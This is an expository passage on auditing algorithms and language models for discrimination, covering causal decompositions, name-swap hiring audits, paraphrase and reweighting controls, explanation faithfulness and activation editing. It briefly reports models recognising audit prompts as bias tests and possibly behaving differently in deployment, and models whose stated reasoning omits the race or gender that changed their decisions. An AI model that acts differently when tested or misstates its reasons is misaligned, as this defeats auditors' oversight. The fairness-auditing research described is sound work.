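The four-part diagram is much easier to draw than a full one because the analyst doesn't have to specify the causal links among the mediators or among the confounders. But the analyst must sort the variables correctly and assume that no unrecorded factor affects, for example, both a mediator and the outcome.

Suppose that a university admits everyone who applies to science and nobody else, and that 50% of women and 70% of men apply to science. The 20-point gap in admission rates could be indirect or direct. The more obvious explanation is that the university decides by department, which would make the gap indirect. But the data would be identical if the university ignored the department and admitted people on an unrecorded test score, with a higher bar for women, and applicants who knew they had cleared their bar chose science. The whole gap would then be direct.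 An auditor who could run the admissions program could tell these explanations apart by changing only the gender entry and checking whether the decision changed.

Even a large dataset may not contain what the analyst needs. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) compares death rates in intensive care between Indigenous and other patients in Australia, and between Black and white patients at a Boston hospital. These deaths are real outcomes, not a model's decisions. A negative figure means the minority group has the higher death rate.

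| Majority death rate minus minority death rate | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious (age and sex; in Australia also socioeconomic status) | +1.8 points | +1.1 |
| Indirect (chronic health, diagnosis, severity) | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Direct | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The totals have opposite signs, but each of the three effects has the same sign in both countries, so the decomposition adds information that the totals lack. The direct effect is harder to interpret, because it suggests that belonging to the minority protects patients who are otherwise alike. Plečko and colleagues think the likely explanation is poorer access to primary care. More minority patients would then enter intensive care with conditions that a doctor could have treated earlier, which would make their average case less severe. In Australia, Indigenous people were 182% more likely than others to enter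 intensive care for a medical reason, and the protective effect appeared among medical admissions in both countries.

So the "direct" effect in such a study includes everything that the recorded mediators and confounders don't account for, such as how people came to be in the data, whereas in an experiment on a program it includes only the program's response to one field.

### When the two approaches disagree

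The university that admits 80% of science applicants regardless of gender has no proxy for gender by Datta and colleagues' standard, at least with a threshold of 0.1, because department and gender are only weakly associated (d = 0.016). Yet in the diagram, the entire 14-point gap runs through the choice of department. An input that is weakly associated with the sensitive attribute can still carry a large indirect effect if the decision depends on it heavily enough.

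A proxy can also have a positive influence score when race has no causal effect on the decision. Suppose a lender serves two districts and approves everyone from one and nobody from the other. Half the applicants are Black and half are white, with 90% of Black applicants living in one district and 90% of white applicants in the other. District is then a proxy for race with d = 0.36 and an influence of 0.5, however this pattern arose. In the causal approach, the 80-point gap in approval rates is an indirect effect if race influenced where these people live. If older historical causes shaped both race and district, the gap is spurious and race has no causal effect on the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, which would make the gap spurious.

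This choice arises with the COMPAS data. Rho and colleagues' diagram has no path from race to the score, so they classified the whole gap in high scores between Black and other defendants as spurious. They estimated this spurious effect at 25 percentage points, with an interval of 23 to 28. Plečko and Bareinboim's diagram has arrows from race to the charge and prior offences, so it allows part of the gap to be indirect. Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect on an algorithm's output should count as unfair anyway, since it may run through, for example, a defendant's zip code. A test for proxy use would give the same result under either diagram, but it requires the program's code.

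## Measuring the use of sensitive attributes in language models

When a large language model screens a job application, it reads text with no separate field for sex that an auditor can change. The applicant's sex may be apparent from a first name, a pronoun, an honorific or membership of a women's engineering society. Auditors edit the text and compare the model's outputs for the two versions. Most swap the name, often along with the pronouns. Others change a stated attribute, such as "a 34-year-old woman", or have another language model rewrite the text.

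The name swap comes from field experiments such as the 2004 study with fictitious résumés. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models, using short, model-written decision scenarios. They found that bias fell sharply when they told the model being tested not to let demographics influence its decision.

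### What else an edit changes

In the moving company's table, changing "woman" to "man" alters only one entry. Changing "Mrs. Emily Walker" to "Mr. Ryan Allen" also removes the information that the applicant is married, and names can suggest income, education and citizenship as well as sex and race.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) measured how much an applicant's gender and racial or ethnic group affect the salary a language model estimates. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in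 all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

But the male versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". In a further test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, honorific and pronouns. With the wording held fixed, a male name, honorific and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior expert. Male-coded wording raised it in all four models for both recruiters. Where the name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The rest is an effect of wording, which could also apply to a man who calls himself empathetic. This effect isn't a response to the applicant's stated sex, though an auditor may still object to the wording as a proxy for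 it.

Language models may also react to almost any change in a text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. When they applied this check to an earlier study of clinical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, which is close to the six expected by chance if each test used the usual 5% level.

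Gender can have an effect even if swapping it changes answers about as often as paraphrasing does. Paraphrases might push answers in random directions, while swapping "man" for "woman" consistently pushes them towards less treatment. Yang and colleagues therefore also estimate the direction of an effect. They did find a clear gender bias when the task was to guess a person's occupation from a short biography.

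Having a model rewrite the text introduces another error, because the rewriter may also fix things it wasn't asked to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score the answers of other language models. One test measured whether starting a film review with a vowel affected its score. One review that started with a vowel was full of typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone who simply compared the two scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

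Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites:

effect = R(rewritten to start with a consonant, then back to a vowel) − R(rewritten to start with a consonant)

Here R is the reward model's score. Both rewrites scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. When Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words in reviews that started with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate got steadily worse, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

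The errors cancel only if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, which is doubtful for sex. If a rewriter replaces "decisive" with "empathetic" whenever it turns a man into a woman, and does the reverse when it turns a woman into a man, the two rewrites still differ in these adjectives. The measured effect then includes the effect of the adjectives, which Keita and colleagues found can be as large as the effect of the name.

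### Simple and realistic hiring prompts

Even a clean edit measures the model's response only in the setting the auditor chose. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether results from simple prompts carry over to prompts like those an employer might write. They used 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. They included one of four instructions against bias in every prompt and averaged the results over the four.

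With a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by no more than about 2 percentage points in the four open-weight models tested. A more detailed prompt added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

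Other changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the measurable gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about the same size after they deleted it from the prompt.

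In the tables discussed earlier, artificial records could make a model appear to use an input in ways that would never affect a real person. Here the artificial prompt hid a dependence that appeared under more realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that even the realistic prompts typically lacked a detailed job description. An employer who wants to know how its own system behaves should therefore run the swap with its own prompt, job descriptions and selection rate.

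### Audits of newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real American job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer on 24,024 pairs. The paper reports gaps in callback rates and counts of pairs with different answers, which give the percentages in the last column:

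| Model | White callback rate minus Black | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 15.2% |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, so many of the changed decisions cancel in the average. However, the last column doesn't measure the use of race alone, because any two names differ in other ways too. Comparing pairs of white names would show how often the models' answers change for reasons unrelated to race.

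GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between model generations, but they tested only one model from 2023, so their evidence about the older generation is limited. The direction of a gap may also depend on the question. Most of the newer models in this audit favoured women for callbacks, but all five models that Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher salaries for the male versions.

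Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models: the open-weight Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, and the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They combined 12 applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage with 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. The ratings varied slightly by setting:

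| Setting | Black rating minus white | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.047 | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Lending | +0.045 | +0.016 to +0.074 |
| Triage | +0.003 | −0.015 to +0.021 |

In the yes-or-no hiring task, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and white names differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

To test what the audit could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They estimated a disparity of 0.50 rank positions at 0.48, but their estimate for one of 0.10 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A nonsignificant result in the rankings is therefore weak evidence against small effects, except in hiring, where 12,000 additional ranked candidates let them rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions.

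The design of the audit mattered at least as much as the names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions. In a test of different wordings, Black applicants at first appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white ones, but the schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of wording on the gap shrank to 0.01 or 0.02 points. When asked to explain the purpose of the request in their own words, the models described 89% of the comparisons between identical applications with different names as tests of fairness or bias. Models that recognise a test may behave differently in deployment.

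These are good results for the newer models, but the prompts were minimal and didn't describe an employer or its selection policy. Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps with minimal prompts, but the same models showed large gaps when the researchers added realistic details.

### Carrying an effect to other texts

An audit's résumés may also differ from those an employer receives. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, propose correcting for this by reweighting results from one collection of texts to match another. They studied how features of a text affect human readers, but the same weights can be applied to a model's responses.

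Let R be the collection for which the analyst has responses and T the collection of interest. If text Xᵢ received the response Yᵢ, the estimated average response in T is

average in T ≈ (1/n) Σ [P_T(Xᵢ) / P_R(Xᵢ)] × Yᵢ

where P_T and P_R are the probabilities of the text in each collection. Texts that are more typical of T than of R count for more. The analyst makes this estimate separately for texts with and without the feature, and the difference is the feature's effect in T.

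Nobody knows the probability of an entire résumé, but an analyst can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to guess which collection a text comes from. If the collections are the same size and the classifier gives a text an 80% chance of coming from T, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Suppose an audit finds that a male name raises the interview rate by 6 points for programmers and 1 point for nurses, and that 80% of the audit's résumés are from programmers and 20% from nurses. The average effect is 5 points. If 20% of a hospital's applicants are programmers and 80% are nurses, the audit's results for programmers get a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and its results for nurses get a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The average effect for the hospital is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 × 1 = 2 points.

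Lin and colleagues tested the method on comments from the social networks Reddit and Gab, which readers had labelled as hateful or not. Mentioning family had no significant effect on the label in the Reddit data. When the researchers reweighted that data to match Gab, mentioning family made readers less likely to consider a comment hateful, consistent with estimates made directly from the Gab data. The classifier version of the method estimated the average response with an error of 0.257 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.351 for a model trained on Reddit and applied to Gab. A version that used GPT-3 to estimate the probabilities had a much larger error, 0.943, because tiny probabilities produced unstable ratios.

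They compare texts that have a feature with texts that don't, so their estimates include the effect of whatever usually accompanies the feature, such as the other positive emotion that tends to come with optimism. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) calls this the natural effect and contrasts it with an isolated effect, for which the rest of the text has the same distribution in both groups. An audit of use needs the isolated effect, and an auditor can get closer to it by reweighting the differences within name-swapped pairs, as in the hospital example.

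Reweighting also requires overlap between the collections. If a kind of text never occurs in R, no weighting can recover the response to it. An auditor therefore can't use reweighting to estimate results for the realistic prompts of Karvonen and Marks from results for their simple ones. None of the simple prompts describes a company's culture, so no weighting of their results can show the effect of such a description.

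### Effects of concepts and the reasons models give

Unlike a decision tree, a language model can be asked to explain its decision. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compare a model's explanations with the measured effects of the information in a question. They divide this information into concepts, such as two job candidates' ages, genders and skills. The procedure has five steps:

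1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question and groups them into broader categories.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. The analyst measures how far the distribution of answers moved from the original.
5. The analyst counts how often the explanations cite each concept and calculates how well these rates correlate with the measured effects.

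For the fourth step, let p(y) be the share of answer y for the original question and p′(y) its share for an altered one. The effect is

Σ p′(y) ln[p′(y) / p(y)]

averaged over the altered versions. It is zero if the answers don't change. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose the better nurse from a 54-year-old man (A) and a 26-year-old woman (B), and chose A 26% of the time. With the genders swapped, it chose A 70% of the time. The effect of gender is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

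Estimates from fifty answers are noisy, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size. They used 30 questions designed to elicit social bias. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the model has to choose which of them is "generally incompetent" or answer "undetermined".

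| Concept | GPT-4o: effect | Cited | GPT-3.5: effect | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0% | 0.04 | 2% |
| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0% | 0.28 | 2% |
| Correlation (estimated) | −0.34 | | 0.72 | |

GPT-3.5 gets a high correlation for this question even though it almost never mentions wealth, which substantially affected its answers. The correlation covers all the concepts, so an auditor concerned with one concept should look at that concept's row instead.

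The effect has no sign and can combine different kinds of dependence. Both GPT models nearly always answered "undetermined" to the original question, but often chose the man who was asking for help when the reference to wealth was removed. Much of wealth's effect is therefore caution when a sensitive attribute is present, not a preference for one group. But caution doesn't explain why swapping the two men's wealth also made both models more likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich.

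Across the 30 questions, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the intervals were too wide to rank the models. The method also assumes that each concept can change without the others, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in a model trained to reason before it answers. In the 63 résumés they examined for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, its reasoning never mentioned either attribute. An auditor therefore can't rule out an effect of race just because a model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

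### Editing the model's internal state

Since a résumé can reveal race in many ways, another option is to change how the model represents it. Karvonen and Marks did this by editing activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. At each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups and used the rescaled difference as a direction u. If v is the activation for a new text, its position along that direction is v·u. The edit moves this position to the midpoint b between the two groups:

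v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the group averages are 8 and 12, every text gets the value 10.

With this edit, the gaps in realistic prompts were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. When résumés signalled race only through membership of a college's alumni network, the models had favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. The edit reduced this gap too, even though Karvonen and Marks had derived the direction from other texts. This is evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige or location.

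Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In the example, zero is far from both groups, while the midpoint, 10, lies between them. But even the midpoint may be a value that real texts rarely produce. This is the same problem as with records that never occur, except that the unusual values are now inside the network.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that three common kinds of edit produce activations outside the natural range. The geometry makes this likely. For example, suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, at a distance of 1.41 from the centre.

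Leaving the natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but the edit may activate a part of the network that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes max(0, a + b − c − d) and outputs zero for every natural input. One input has the values (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the two classes gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's output becomes 0.5, which alone changes the classification. An auditor who saw this change would wrongly conclude that the edit had revealed how the network normally classifies inputs.

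In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether analysts can detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which of 1.4 million edits had depended on them. In one task, the models continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

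On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far an edited activation is from natural ones did worse than chance at detecting edits that relied on a planted pathway. When one successful edit relied on such a pathway and another didn't, the first scored as more unusual only 21% to 46% of the time. Liu and Chen's own test forces each unit in later layers back into the range it has for natural inputs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. In the same kind of comparison, this test correctly identified the edit that relied on the pathway 82% to 100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual units out of range.

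In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one type of edit on a grammar task, so the problem also occurs in unmodified models. The test can also miss cases. When every unit stayed within its own range and only the combination was unnatural, the test was right only 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models. A refined version did better on most tasks but was still at chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.
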